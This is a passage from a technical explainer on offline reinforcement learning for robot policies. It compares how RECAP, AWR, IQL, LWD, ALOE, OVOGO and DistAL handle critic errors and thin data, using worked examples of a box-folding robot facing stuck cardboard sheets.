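2. The system compares the score with a threshold that the engineers set for each task.
3. If the score is above the threshold, the system adds the text "Advantage: positive" to the policy's input. Otherwise it adds "Advantage: negative". (Human corrections always get the positive label.)
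4. The policy trains on all the actions, good and bad, and learns to reproduce each one from the camera images, the instruction and the label. In a random 30% of examples, the system leaves the label out.
5. On the robot, the input always requests a positive action.

The policy also generates a short description of its next sub-task, such as picking up a cup, before it produces any movements. The advantage label comes after this description, so it affects only the movements. If the description gives the wrong sub-task, setting the label to positive will not change it.

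A wrong label also affects the policy until the next round of training. According to Amin and colleagues, a round takes an average of about 200 hours on an Nvidia H100.

### Which 30 percent?

Both versions of the RECAP paper set the pre-training threshold at the 30th percentile of the values that the critic predicts for a task. This can't be literally correct, because the threshold applies to advantages. Values run from −1 to 0 and advantages cluster around 0, so nearly every action would pass a threshold taken from the values. If the threshold is instead the 30th percentile of advantages, 70% of actions would pass.

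The appendix of the 2025 version gives a different and more believable figure. In pre-training, Amin and colleagues chose each threshold so that about 30% of the demonstration data was labeled positive, as estimated from a random sample of 10,000 data points. In fine-tuning, they generally aimed to label about 40% of the robot's own attempts positive in each round. They lowered this to about 10% for folding T-shirts and shorts, because good demonstrations of that task had produced reliable but slow policies.

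Other teams have mostly followed the appendix. The RECAP baseline in *Learning from Fleet Experience* sets the threshold at the 70th percentile of advantages. *PAVE* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a similar method for policies that also predict future images, labels the top 30% of action chunks positive.

The threshold for a positive label affects how many of those labels are wrong. If the true advantages and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the share of false positives among the positive labels is exactly half the share of actions labeled positive. It is 35% when 70% of actions are labeled positive, 15% when 30% are, and 5% when 10% are. A stricter threshold makes the positive labels more accurate but leaves fewer good examples. This rule does not hold in rare states, where the errors are larger and often have the same sign.

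When a fixed share of actions gets a positive label, some actions get one however badly the robot did. Zhao and colleagues note that their positive label does not guarantee that the action was better than average or that the episode succeeded. Amin and colleagues describe their threshold as a practical choice that may not be optimal, and call for more systematic tests of it.

### The improvement formula

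RECAP's formula for the new policy is

π_new(a | s) ∝ β(a | s) × [ β(a | s, positive) / β(a | s) ]ʷ

Here β(a | s) is the data policy, β(a | s, positive) is the distribution of the logged actions that have a positive label, and w is the **guidance weight**. The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to". By Bayes' rule, the ratio in brackets is proportional to the chance that action a gets a positive label in state s, so

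π_new(a | s) ∝ β(a | s) × P(positive | s, a)ʷ

At w = 0, the policy copies all the actions in the log. At w = 1, RECAP's default, it copies only the positively labeled actions, in proportion to how often they occur. Raising w above 1 shifts the policy further towards the actions that are most consistently labeled positive.

Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, proved that a policy of this form performs at least as well as the data policy, provided that an action's factor in the formula never falls as its true advantage rises. The reason is simple at w = 1. In any state, the data policy's average advantage is zero by definition, so the new policy's average advantage there is

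(covariance of the label and the true advantage) / P(positive | s)

with a positive label counted as 1 and a negative one as 0. If better actions are more likely to get a positive label, the covariance is positive and the policy improves. If the labels are unrelated to the true advantages, the covariance is zero and the policy is no better or worse there than the data. If the critic's errors reverse the order, the covariance is negative, and the new policy does worse in that state than the log it learned from.

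The theorem assumes true advantages and exact sampling from the formula, as Frans and colleagues acknowledge. Neither assumption holds for a robot with a learned critic.

### How a rare action becomes the usual one

At w = 1, the labels multiply an action's probability by

P(positive | s, a) / P(positive | s)

The numerator of this fraction cannot exceed 1, so if 40% of the logged actions in a state have a positive label, no action can become more than 2.5 times as likely as it was in the data. Lifting two stuck sheets happens in 1% of the episodes, so false positives could raise that to at most 2.5%.

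Amplification can be much larger in a rare state because the denominator can be very small. If only one of ten logged actions gets a positive label, the formula raises that action's probability from 10% in the data to 100% in the target policy. With RECAP's 10% threshold, this would happen 39% of the time if each of the ten actions independently had a 10% chance of a positive label.

In the stuck-sheets example, an overestimate of the stuck state gave putting a sheet back a score of −140, so suppose both logged recoveries get a negative label. Suppose also that three of the eight cases of carrying on end up just above the threshold. All the positive examples now show the robot carrying on:

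| | Carries on | Puts one sheet back |
|---|---|---|
| Data policy | 80% | 20% |
| New policy with correct labels | 0% | 100% |
| New policy with these wrong labels | 100% | 0% |

The data policy recovered one time in five, but the new policy never does, even though none of the estimates was extreme and three scores only just passed the threshold. The new policy never recovers because it is conditioned on a label that only a few similar actions have.

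If none of the ten cases gets a positive label, the formula divides zero by zero, and the logged data do not define a positive action. The network will still produce one, based on states that look similar. For two stuck sheets, this is probably the ordinary folding motion.

### When most positive labels are wrong

A critic can be fairly accurate and still produce mostly wrong positive labels in a state where the robot usually acts badly. Suppose 90% of the logged actions in a rare state are bad, and the critic gives a positive label to 10% of the bad actions and 80% of the good ones. The share of bad actions among the positives is

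(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.09 / 0.17 = **53%**

This is still a large improvement on the data, where 90% of the actions were bad. The second case is worse. Good and bad actions are equally common, but the critic gives a positive label to 60% of the bad ones and only 30% of the good ones, perhaps because a bad action leads to a state that it overrates. The bad share is then

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.30 / 0.45 = **67%**

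Here training has made the policy worse than the log. The guidance weight has opposite effects in the two cases:

| Guidance weight | Bad actions when the critic ranks correctly | Bad actions when the critic ranks in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (copy the log) | 90% | 50% |
| 1 | 53% | 67% |
| 2 | 12% | 80% |
| 2.5 | 5% | 85% |

A higher weight on the advantage labels makes the policy favor the actions labeled as better more strongly, whether or not the labels are correct. An engineer who tests the policy mainly in common states, where the critic is usually right, may therefore raise the weight without noticing that the policy gets worse in rare states.

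The table assumes that every bad action has the same chance of a false positive. If the critic instead always labels one kind of bad action positive, and that kind makes up a tenth of the bad actions, a higher weight may not help even in the first case. If it also always labels the same 80% of the good actions positive, the bad share stays at 53% at any weight above zero.

Frans and colleagues found that the guidance weight often improved performance even with a hard threshold. With perfect labels, the weight should have no effect, because P(positive | s, a) is always 0 or 1, and raising either to a power changes nothing. Inconsistent labels may explain the improvement, since they produce probabilities between 0 and 1, which the weight can change. Approximation errors in the policy network could also be responsible.

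### How guidance changes a movement

The policy behind π\*0.6 produces an action chunk by flow matching, which starts from random numbers and shifts them towards a plausible movement in several small steps. Guidance runs the network with and without the label at each step, then combines the two results:

step = (step without label) + w × [ (step with label) − (step without label) ]

At w = 1, the system uses only the labelled step. At w = 2, it doubles the change that the label makes to the movement, and the result can lie beyond anything the labelled or unlabelled version would produce alone. Amin and colleagues found that high weights can push actions to the edge of what the policy has learned and make the robot move too aggressively. They rely mainly on the threshold and use moderate weights of about 1.5 to 2.5 where they help.

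In simulation, Frans and colleagues found that policies generally improved as the weight rose, until performance broke down. They tested weights from 1 to 3 on 17 tasks with a learned critic. Their method matched or beat the alternatives on most tasks but did clearly worse on a few, including a maze where it scored 75% and a version of AWR scored 98%. In other experiments, they used no critic and conditioned the policy on a goal that the logged episode had reached. A fixed weight of 3 then beat plain imitation on most tasks. These goal labels are correct by construction, which may be why a high weight was safer.

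### What the label leaves out

An action gets the same label whether its estimated advantage exceeds the threshold by one step or by 1,000, and whether that estimate is based on ten episodes or 990. RECAP's critic predicts a distribution of returns, but the policy receives none of that information about uncertainty.

Random errors are fairly harmless under this scheme, because they mostly weaken the contrast between good and bad actions. Systematic errors can reverse it. Take the earlier scores for lifting two stuck sheets and for putting one back, add random noise with a standard deviation of 100 steps, and set the threshold at zero:

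| Recorded action | True advantage | Chance of a positive label with noise alone | Chance if the critic also overrates the stuck state by 170 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting two stuck sheets | −150 | 7% | 58% |
| Putting one sheet back | +30 | 62% | 8% |

The contrast can persist despite substantial random error. If the labels were perfect, flipping 20% of them at random would still leave good actions four times as likely as bad ones to be labelled positive. Systematic errors are harder to remove. Zhao and colleagues score each episode with a critic that was not trained on it, so the critic cannot have memorised the outcome. They note that this does not prevent bias or compensate for poor data coverage.

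### Weights instead of labels

AWR keeps the size of the advantage. As *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (2019) describes it, the policy imitates the logged actions, but each one counts in proportion to

exp( A / τ )

where τ is a temperature that the engineers choose. A lower temperature concentrates the training on the highest-scoring actions. If the estimate contains an error e, the weight becomes exp((A + e)/τ), so **the error multiplies the weight by exp(e/τ)**. At a temperature of 50 steps, the 170-step overestimate makes lifting two sheets count 30 times as much as it should, and the matching underestimate makes the recovery count a thirtieth as much.

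Which method copes better with an error depends on the error's size. Return to the simple reward of 1 for a good box, where carrying on has a true advantage of −0.11 and putting a sheet back has +0.44. Suppose the critic overrates only carrying on. With a temperature of 0.1 for AWR and a threshold of zero for the labels, the two ideal policies would put a sheet back this often:

| Error in the advantage of carrying on | AWR | Positive label |
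|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 100% |
| +0.2 | 89% | 20% |
| +0.6 | 13% | 20% |
| +0.8 | 2% | 20% |

An error of 0.2 raises the estimated advantage of carrying on to just above zero. Both actions are then labelled positive, so the policy trained on the labels goes back to choosing them in the same proportions as the data. AWR still strongly favours the recovery, because its estimated advantage is +0.44, compared with +0.09 for carrying on. As the error grows, AWR shifts further towards the mistake of carrying on, while the policy trained on the labels gets no worse. A label threshold of 0.2 would have corrected the label in the second row of the table, but not in the last two.

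Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, point out that AWR can also overfit, because a few actions with very large weights can dominate training. Amin and colleagues object that AWR in effect throws away much of the data by giving it little weight. Advantage conditioning also trains on the bad actions, as examples of what a negative label means.

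### Following the critic's gradient

A policy can learn to output the action the critic scores highest, rather than learn from reweighted logged actions. Training computes the critic's gradient, the direction in which a small change to the action raises Q fastest, and adjusts the policy so that its actions move in that direction. An added imitation term keeps the policy's actions close to those in the data. LWD, the system with 16 robots, also uses critic gradients.

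Such a policy can go somewhat beyond the logged actions, which Park and colleagues consider an advantage. AWR cannot, since its actions always lie between those in the data. But going beyond the logged actions also exposes the policy to extrapolation error, and an overestimate such as the 0.70 for peeling the sheets apart can pull it towards an action that no robot has tried. AWR and advantage conditioning multiply the data policy's probabilities, so in theory an action with zero probability in the log keeps zero probability.

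RECAP would need a different critic to use this method, because its critic estimates state values, which have no gradient with respect to the action. Amin and colleagues add that standard policy gradients are hard to apply to flow-matching policies, which do not readily give the probability of an action.

### RECAP's results

Amin and colleagues compared the final policies with the same model trained only on earlier data and demonstrations of each task. Adding the robots' data more than doubled successes per hour on diverse laundry and espresso, and roughly halved the failures. The team trained the laundry policy on 11 types of clothing but measured it on button-up shirts, one of the hardest. Success rates were above 90% on every task except diverse laundry. Most of the remaining failures in box assembly happened because the robot ran out of time.

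These results show that imperfect labels can still produce a large improvement. The improvement doesn't measure how accurate the labels were, because the final policies also benefited from new data and human corrections.

A comparison on T-shirts and shorts comes closer to isolating the effect of the labels. The team trained AWR on the data collected for RECAP, using advantages from RECAP's critic. It also tried a version of PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. RECAP had by far the most successes per hour. AWR had a reasonable success rate but was much slower, and PPO was stable only with a very tight limit on its updates. Both methods had difficulty improving on RECAP's starting policy.

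The data slightly favored the two alternatives, because better policies trained with RECAP had collected some of it. But the pre-training also differed, since AWR started from a model that had never trained with advantage labels. In *ALOE*'s phone-accessory task, AWR did no worse than a version of RECAP. The evidence does not establish that training with advantage labels generally works better than weighting examples by advantage.

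### The collar test

The team also tested whether RECAP could remove one specific mistake. The robot had to fold a single orange T-shirt within 200 seconds, with the collar centred and facing up. Every episode began with the shirt lying flat in a position that often led the starting policy to fold it wrongly. After two rounds of 600 trajectories each, the policy succeeded 97% of the time.

The hard state occurred in all 1,200 trajectories of the collar test. Two stuck sheets occur in only 1% of the invented fleet's episodes, so 1,200 episodes would contain about 12 cases, and collecting 1,200 cases would take about 120,000 episodes. The collar test is good evidence that advantage labels can remove a frequent mistake, but we can't conclude from it whether they can remove one that the fleet seldom makes.

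The result also may not come from autonomous data alone. The main text of both versions describes the test as learning without human corrections, but the 2025 appendix lists 658 correction episodes for it, along with about 1,000 autonomous ones.

Engineers can also deliberately set up a rare problem repeatedly. *RePO-VLA* (2026) forces slips and displaced objects, then records the corrections. It notes that ordinary robot attempts contain fewer severe failures than data collected this way. For a box-assembly fleet, someone could hand the robot two stuck sheets a few hundred times. This only works for problems that people already know about.

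### Predicting the label directly

Since the policy uses only a label, the critic may not need to estimate exact values. In *ALIGN*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), like Yu and colleagues, are concerned about the noise from subtracting two value estimates. They add that applying a threshold then turns small errors into flipped labels. Their method trains a classifier to predict the label directly from two images of the same episode.

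The classifier trains on ordinary successful episodes, in which later nearly always means closer to finished. If the second image comes more than 30 frames after the first, the correct answer is positive. To label a moment in the log, the classifier compares the current image with the one 50 frames earlier. (RECAP looks 50 steps ahead instead.)

The team tested ALIGN on stacking bowls and hanging a key, with 100 ordinary and 100 retry-heavy training episodes per task. In separate test episodes, they counted the 20 to 30 frames after each deliberate mistake as bad and all other frames as good. Precision is the share of positive labels that are correct, and recall is the share of good frames that get a positive label. Both policies in this comparison received the label as text. Each success rate comes from 30 attempts.

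| Task | Labels | Precision | Recall | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking bowls | RECAP-style | 98.1% | 71.1% | 50.0% |
| Stacking bowls | ALIGN | 97.7% | 79.2% | 70.0% |
| Hanging a key | RECAP-style | 91.4% | 85.8% | 26.7% |
| Hanging a key | ALIGN | 90.7% | 89.1% | 40.0% |

ALIGN's better labels came entirely from higher recall. The precision and recall figures imply that ALIGN wrongly marked about a third more bad frames positive than the RECAP-style labels did on bowls, and about an eighth more on the key task. A precision of 98% is easy to reach when nearly all frames are good. If 95% of the frames were good, the RECAP-style labels would still have marked about a quarter of the bad ones positive.

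The high recall also suggests that the RECAP-style baseline labeled well over half of all frames positive. The team says it followed RECAP's "30% rule", so it may have marked the lowest 30% negative instead of the highest 30% positive. The baseline would then differ from the version in RECAP's appendix.

Wang and colleagues also found that a correct label may have little effect on the policy. A label in the text input has to pass through the large vision-language network before it reaches the part that generates movements. When they fed ALIGN's labels directly into every layer of that part, success rose from 70.0% to 90.0% on bowls and from 40.0% to 56.7% on the key task. With 30 attempts each, these differences are uncertain. If the effect is real, feeding labels in this way will also make the policy follow false positives more closely.

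ALIGN would probably not help with the stuck sheets. Its classifier never trains on examples of failure, so it would classify a double edge of cardboard that looks like a half-folded box as progress.

### Is the critic the main problem?

Park and colleagues question how much a better critic would help. They name three possible causes of poor performance: wrong values, poor policy extraction, and a policy that generalises badly to new states. To separate the first two, they varied the amount of training data for the critic and the policy independently, in 15,488 training runs across eight simulated environments.

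The extraction method often mattered more than the value-learning method. With the same kind of critic, a simulated walking robot scored 99 using AWR and 191 using critic gradients with an imitation term. Critic gradients matched or beat AWR in 15 of 16 settings, and Park and colleagues recommend them over AWR in every case.

For the third cause, they let policies trained offline continue to learn online in six tasks, and compared the policies' actions with those of an expert. In many of the tasks, the actions became more accurate in the states that the policy itself visited but not on the original data, which suggests that the policies had already learned about as much as they could on that data. They therefore recommend collecting data that cover many states, even if some of the actions are poor.

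When three sheets are stuck together, no action in that state ever gets a label, so the robot's behaviour depends on how the policy generalises.

The argument is weaker for mistakes in states that appear in the log, because Park and colleagues measured average performance, which hardly changes if a critic is wrong in 1% of episodes. They report one exception, a large maze for a four-legged robot, where the choice of value-learning method mattered more. They attribute this to long episodes, poor-quality data and rewards that come only at the goal. A robot fleet's log has all three features, with thousands of steps per episode, many mediocre attempts and one success label per episode.

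## Methods that lower estimates where data are thin

Several methods are meant to keep a critic from overestimating the value of states and actions that the log barely covers. Some exclude untried actions from the training targets. Others include them but lower the value estimate when several critics' estimates differ. Methods of the second kind need a way to detect thin data, and the usual signs are less reliable than they seem.

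### The best of the logged actions

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, introduced a critic that never evaluates an unlogged action during training. Instead of the highest value among all possible actions, implicit Q-learning (IQL) approximates the highest value among the logged ones, using two networks:

V(s) ← the number that minimises the average of w × [ Q(s, a) − V(s) ]² over the logged actions a

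Q(s, a) ← r + γ × V(s′)

The weight w is τ for an action valued above V(s) and 1 − τ for one valued below it. At τ = 0.5, V is the ordinary average. At τ = 0.9, actions valued above V(s) count nine times as much as those valued below it, which raises V. The result, called an expectile, approaches the highest value among the logged actions as τ approaches 1.

| τ | Value of the state with two stuck sheets |
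|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16 |
| 0.7 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.43 |
| 0.99 | 0.58 |

Peeling the sheets apart has no effect on these numbers because no logged transition contains it.

IQL uses two networks to avoid overvaluing actions that succeeded by luck. If one of the eight cases of carrying on succeeded by chance, the τ = 0.9 expectile taken directly over those eight outcomes would be 0.56. IQL instead averages over outcomes when it trains Q, which gives 0.13, and only then favours the better actions. Q-Transformer's maximum rule lacks this protection.

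The averaging depends on the network, though, because no two camera images are identical and each logged image and action therefore has only one outcome. If a large network memorised all ten stuck-sheets episodes, and only the lucky one had succeeded, the action values would be one 1 and nine 0s. With τ = 0.9, that lucky success would raise the state's value from 0 to 0.50.

In IQL, a higher expectile τ brings V closer to the value of the best logged action but also makes V more sensitive to errors in Q. In *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023), setting τ too high cut IQL's total score by 16.2%.

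Unlike fitting the data policy's values, IQL can combine parts of different episodes. If a robot puts the extra sheet back and then ruins the box for another reason, IQL can join that recovery to the good folds in other episodes. Kostrikov and colleagues report that methods with a single improvement step did very poorly on mazes that require this.

### A quantile that falls as entropy rises

Wang and colleagues based the critic of LWD, the system with 16 robots, on IQL. For each state, a network predicts the distribution of the critic's scores for the actions logged there, using 201 bins from −0.1 to 1.1. The training target then uses a quantile of that distribution, which is the score that a share τ of the logged actions do not exceed:

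Q(s, c) ← rewards during chunk c + γᴴ × [ τ-quantile of the scores at the next state ]

τ = τ_base − 0.3 × entropy

Entropy ranges from 0, when the distribution is all in one bin, to 1, when it is spread equally over all bins. LWD uses high entropy as a sign of uncertainty and lowers the quantile τ in response. The base value of τ is 0.6 offline and 0.9 online, and τ always stays within a fixed range.

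The offline and online settings give very different values for the stuck sheets. In that state, 80% of the logged actions score 0.05 and 20% score 0.60, so the entropy is only 0.09. Offline, τ is 0.57 and the state's value is 0.05, which is below even the data policy's average of 0.16. Online, τ is 0.87, which is past the 80% mark, so the value is 0.60. The critic can still score the recovery correctly in both settings, but the offline value is what the state would be worth if the robot always carried on.

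Entropy also ignores how far apart the bins are. Scores spread evenly over 17 neighbouring bins have an entropy of 0.53, even though they differ by only about 0.1. The rule would lower τ much more for that small spread than for the stuck sheets, where the choice of action determines whether the box is likely to succeed.

The team compared this critic with IQL's expectile regression on eight tasks. Four were short grocery-restocking tasks, and the other four, such as making tea or a cocktail, took three to five minutes.

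| Critic | Short tasks, offline | Long tasks, offline | Short tasks, online | Long tasks, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectile | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Distribution with adaptive quantile | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

Wang and colleagues write that their critic did better on all tasks, but their detailed results show lower offline scores on two of the grocery tasks.

A second test fixed the quantile at 0.52, the average that the adaptive rule had produced offline. The adaptive rule raised the average offline score from 0.84 to 0.88. Most of the gain came from two grocery tasks and cocktail making. Scores fell slightly on three tasks, including packing shoes, which dropped from 0.90 to 0.86.

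The expectile critic's offline average was also 0.84. Predicting a distribution therefore did not improve the offline average until the team added the adaptive quantile, although it did help on the long tasks. The lack of overall improvement is consistent with the team's proof that, for a fixed τ and the same type of loss, fitting a distribution and then computing a statistic from it has the same ideal solution as fitting that statistic directly.

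### Scoring what the current policy would do

*ALOE* bootstraps from actions that the current policy would choose, so that an operator's skill doesn't inflate its value estimates. This introduces some extrapolation error, which ALOE uses three methods to limit.

The method scores chunks of 50 commands, or 1.7 seconds of movement, which shortens the chain of backups. On a task of putting a phone into a tight container and closing the lid, the success rate rose from 70% with one-command targets to 85% with 50-command targets, and tasks completed per hour rose from 53 to 83.

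Second, it trains several critics and uses the lowest estimate when it updates the policy:

A = lowest Q(s, logged chunk) − average of lowest Q(s, c′), with c′ drawn from the current policy

Third, ALOE limits how much one overestimated advantage A can affect training. The policy imitates each logged chunk with weight exp(A / 0.5), as in AWR, but ALOE clips the exponent to a fixed range, which caps the weight. Without clipping, success fell by two to five points on three tasks, and the training loss varied eight times as much.

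The policy never copies an untried action directly, but overestimating that action's value can still distort the value estimates of earlier states or raise the average that logged actions must exceed.

| Task | DAgger | AWR with values fitted to returns | ALOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing a phone | 43% | 65% | 80% |
| Folding laundry | 43% | 52% | 59% |
| Sorting products | 82% | 80% | 87% |
| Packing phone accessories | 55% | 80% | 95% |

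On the last task, ALOE also beat the RECAP version described earlier by 25 points. ALOE led AWR on every task, but with 60 trials per figure, only its lead on phone accessories is clearly larger than chance would explain.

Sorting objects that were missing from training is a more direct test of thin data. ALOE succeeded 69% of the time, DAgger 63% and AWR 39%, so AWR, which uses a critic fitted to returns, did worse than DAgger, which uses no critic. The team also varied how ALOE combined its critics' estimates on these objects. Using the lowest of four estimates gave 75% success, the lowest of two 70%, a single critic 60%, and the average of two 45%. This order supports pessimism, but averaging two critics should not be much worse than using one. Each figure has a standard error of about six points, so part of the pattern is probably noise.

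The team then tested the critic on deliberately odd actions, such as random shaking, and it scored them below actions that led to a precise insertion. The result is reassuring, but the test was easy because shaking looks nothing like useful work. Peeling two sheets apart would be a harder test because it looks purposeful.

In a related plot from the phone-accessory task, a critic fitted to recorded outcomes gave high advantage to moments when the gripper had closed on nothing, while ALOE's critic gave it to the approach and the actual grasp. An empty grasp counts as a failure in this task, so evidence against it was available to both critics. The plot illustrates a plausible error in outcome-fitted critics but does not show how often it occurs.

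### Improving the policy on untried actions

LWD's critic never uses an untried action in its targets, but its policy update does depend on untried actions. The system starts from a fixed imitation policy, generates a complete action chunk, and computes the critic's gradient at that chunk. A method called adjoint matching turns the gradient into a small correction for every step of the flow that produced the chunk, which avoids the unstable calculation of passing the gradient back through all the steps. The ideal result is

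π_new(c | s) ∝ π_imitation(c | s) × exp( Q(s, c) / λ )

The formula limits the harm from a wrong gradient. With the team's setting of λ = 2 and values between 0 and 1, it can raise one chunk's probability relative to another's by a factor of at most 1.65. Peeling would therefore stay rare even if the critic overrated it at 0.70. But the same limit means that the rate of putting a sheet back would rise only from 20% to about 25%.

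The whole system did well in practice:

| Policy | Four grocery tasks | Four long tasks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of demonstrations | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| DAgger with human takeovers | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| RECAP, multi-task version | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| LWD, offline | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| LWD, online | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Human raters gave each step of the long tasks a full point, half a point if it needed one retry or had a minor flaw, or nothing, so the scores are not success rates.

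The RECAP figure comes from Wang and colleagues' adaptation, which used one advantage threshold for all eight tasks, whereas Amin and colleagues set a separate threshold for each task. The adaptation trained on two rounds of about 60 robot-hours each, without human corrections, while LWD's online stage used about 60 robot-hours, including corrections. RECAP scored higher than offline LWD on tea (0.84 against 0.72) and fruit juice (0.82 against 0.74) but lower on the other two long tasks. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for LWD's online system than for its offline critic.

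Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *OVOGO* that a critic trained only on logged actions provides too little information about new ones. They trained a critic much like LWD's and used it to choose between actions generated by the policy. On RoboTwin, a set of simulated two-armed tasks, success rose only from 60.7% to 61.0%. The critic gave nearly the same score to every generated action near a logged one. Keeping untried actions out of the targets prevented false values from spreading, but it also meant that the critic's scores did not distinguish good new actions from bad ones.

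OVOGO ranks untried actions without assigning them target values. For each logged action chunk in a successful episode, it compares the chunk with a slightly altered copy, a more strongly altered copy, a random action and a mismatched action from elsewhere in the task. The critic learns to score the logged chunk above all four, and the slightly altered copy above the strongly altered one. For a failed episode, the critic learns only to score the logged chunk above a random action. The training penalty for each pair shrinks as the gap between their scores widens, and reaches zero when the gap is 1, the full range of possible returns.

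The policy then generates eight chunks for each logged observation, and ten critic outputs score each chunk. OVOGO makes a chunk more likely only if all ten outputs score it above the group's average, and less likely only if all ten score it below. The size of the update follows the output that places the chunk closest to that average.

| Method | RoboTwin | DexJoCo | LIBERO | Stacking blocks, real robot |
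|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 60.7% | 27.5% | 71.4% | 9 of 20 |
| RECAP | 64.2% | 29.0% | 76.1% | 13 of 20 |
| LWD | 67.1% | 32.4% | 75.2% | 13 of 20 |
| OVOGO | 68.2% | 36.9% | 78.4% | 16 of 20 |

OVOGO's lead over LWD is clear only on DexJoCo. On RoboTwin the lead is about one point, and three extra successes in 20 trials could easily be chance. The OVOGO team reproduced LWD itself because the official code was unavailable. DexJoCo and LIBERO are both simulated.

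When the critic used only the rankings, success on RoboTwin fell to 55.9%, below the starting policy, so the critic needs both the recorded returns and the rankings.

The rankings are based on the assumption that small changes to a successful action usually do less harm than large ones. Yang and colleagues tested this by disturbing the starting policy's actions on RoboTwin. A small disturbance lowered success from 60.7% to 56.1%, and doubling it lowered success to 49.4%. These results support the assumption on average, but it can fail where the logged action was a mistake. If carrying on with two sheets succeeds by luck, OVOGO learns to score that action above all nearby actions, including slightly better ones.

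### A cost for unfamiliar images

While the methods above mainly lower estimates for unfamiliar actions, DistAL, the image-distance reward of O'Mahoney and Havoutis, penalizes unfamiliar states. An image encoder turns each camera image into a list of numbers. The penalty for each step is the average distance between its image and the ten most similar images in the starting policy's training data, scaled to between 0 and 1. DistAL keeps RECAP's large penalty for a failed episode.

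DistAL penalizes unfamiliar states, so even an accurate critic gives them lower values. It does not lower uncertain estimates after the critic has produced them. Of the methods here, only DistAL directly measures how far a state lies from earlier data.

DistAL's advantage over the RECAP-style reward was clearest on the network-cable task described earlier. In simulation, average success was 75.1% for the starting policy, 77.2% with the RECAP-style reward and 78.4% with DistAL. The gap between the last two is small compared with the variation between training runs. DistAL helped most when a test changed the camera position or the surface textures. When only the lighting changed, it scored 93.3%, against 95.6% for the RECAP-style reward and 96.0% for the starting policy. That drop may be noise, but a penalty on harmless visual changes would also produce it.

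Distance is an imperfect sign of thin data because it depends on which differences the encoder represents. If the encoder does not distinguish two stuck sheets from one folded sheet, DistAL will treat the stuck sheets as well covered by the data, even though they are one of the rarest states in the log.

### Varied outcomes and missing data

The other methods use some kind of spread as a sign of thin data. ALOE and OVOGO use disagreement between critics, and LWD uses the spread of scores among logged actions. *Noisy-Space Policy Gradient for Diffusion Policies in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lowers its critic's values according to the variance across an ensemble, and explicitly describes this as penalising actions with limited support in the data.

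But a value can be uncertain for two different reasons. The outcome may vary even when the robot does the same thing in the same situation, and more data will not change that. Or the fleet may have too few cases to know the average outcome, and more data would help. Researchers call these aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The following cases (invented, like the others) show how far apart they can be:

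| Situation | Logged successes | Spread of recorded outcomes | What the log says about the true chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding worn cardboard | 500 of 1,000 | As wide as possible | Probably between 47% and 53% |
| Putting one stuck sheet back | 2 of 2 | None | Could still be as low as 22% |
| Holding three stuck sheets | No cases | None recorded | Nothing |

A 22% chance would produce two successes in a row about one time in twenty. A critic that predicts a distribution of outcomes, such as RECAP's, should give its widest distribution to the worn cardboard, which has the best data. For three stuck sheets, the critic may well output the narrow, favourable distribution it learned for a single sheet.

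LWD computes its entropy from a distribution of the critic's scores for the different actions logged in a state. Wang and colleagues describe this distribution as preserving the varied returns of the same state and action, but in their equations each score is already an average over outcomes. If a state has only one logged action, a network that fits the log exactly gives all the probability to one score. The entropy is then zero, so LWD uses its most optimistic quantile where it has the least data.

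The entropy also fell during LWD's offline training, which the team interprets as growing confidence. The logged data did not change during that stage, so the critic became more certain without any new evidence about rare states.

The labelling method alone can widen the predicted distribution. *Value as Memory* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a robot's actions before a human takeover two training targets. One treats the attempt as a failure that ended at the takeover, and the other follows the whole episode to its outcome. The predicted distribution is meant to contain both. A state from which operators have rescued the robot hundreds of times could therefore have a wide distribution because of its labels, even though data there are plentiful.

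Disagreement between critics is a better sign of missing data, since critics that start from different random weights can extrapolate differently. As with double Q-learning, this works only if the critics' errors are fairly independent. *Why So Pessimistic?* (2022), which ALOE cites in support of taking the lowest estimate, makes this point in its subtitle. However, ALOE's critics are separate outputs of one Transformer, and OVOGO's ten outputs share an encoder, so their errors may be less independent than the method requires.

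Correlated errors can make OVOGO's agreement rule much less reliable. Suppose a generated chunk is exactly average, so any difference in its scores is error. Ten outputs with independent errors would all err in the same direction only 0.2% of the time. If their errors had a correlation of 0.9, they would do so about 61% of the time, and the policy would change because of error alone.

Training the critics fully independently would not solve the problem of the stuck sheets either. When two stuck sheets look the same as one folded sheet, a hundred separately trained critics would all learn the same average value for the image, so their estimates would match but be badly wrong for the two sheets.

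A policy can produce similar actions each time it is sampled and still fail. O'Mahoney and Havoutis drew 16 action chunks from a policy for the same observation and tested whether a wide spread among them predicted failure. At individual moments the spread scored 0.51, where 0.5 is chance, so the actions varied about as much when the policy was failing as when it was succeeding. Image distance scored 0.67 on the same test.

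### Recoveries that caution suppresses

Suppose an ensemble's average estimates are correct, at 0.60 for putting a sheet back and 0.05 for carrying on. The recovery has only two logged cases, so the critics' estimates of it have a standard deviation of 0.30. Carrying on is more common, and its estimates have a standard deviation of 0.02. A cautious system might subtract some multiple of the standard deviation:

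| Penalty | Putting one sheet back | Carrying on | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.05 | Putting one back |
| 1 standard deviation | 0.30 | 0.03 | Putting one back |
| 2 standard deviations | 0.00 | 0.01 | Carrying on |

With the largest penalty, the system prefers an action that fails 95% of the time because it is more certain about the failure.

OVOGO's rule is milder. If one of the ten outputs conflicts with the others on a new recovery, the critic moves the policy neither toward that recovery nor away from it, so the recovery stays as rare as it was.

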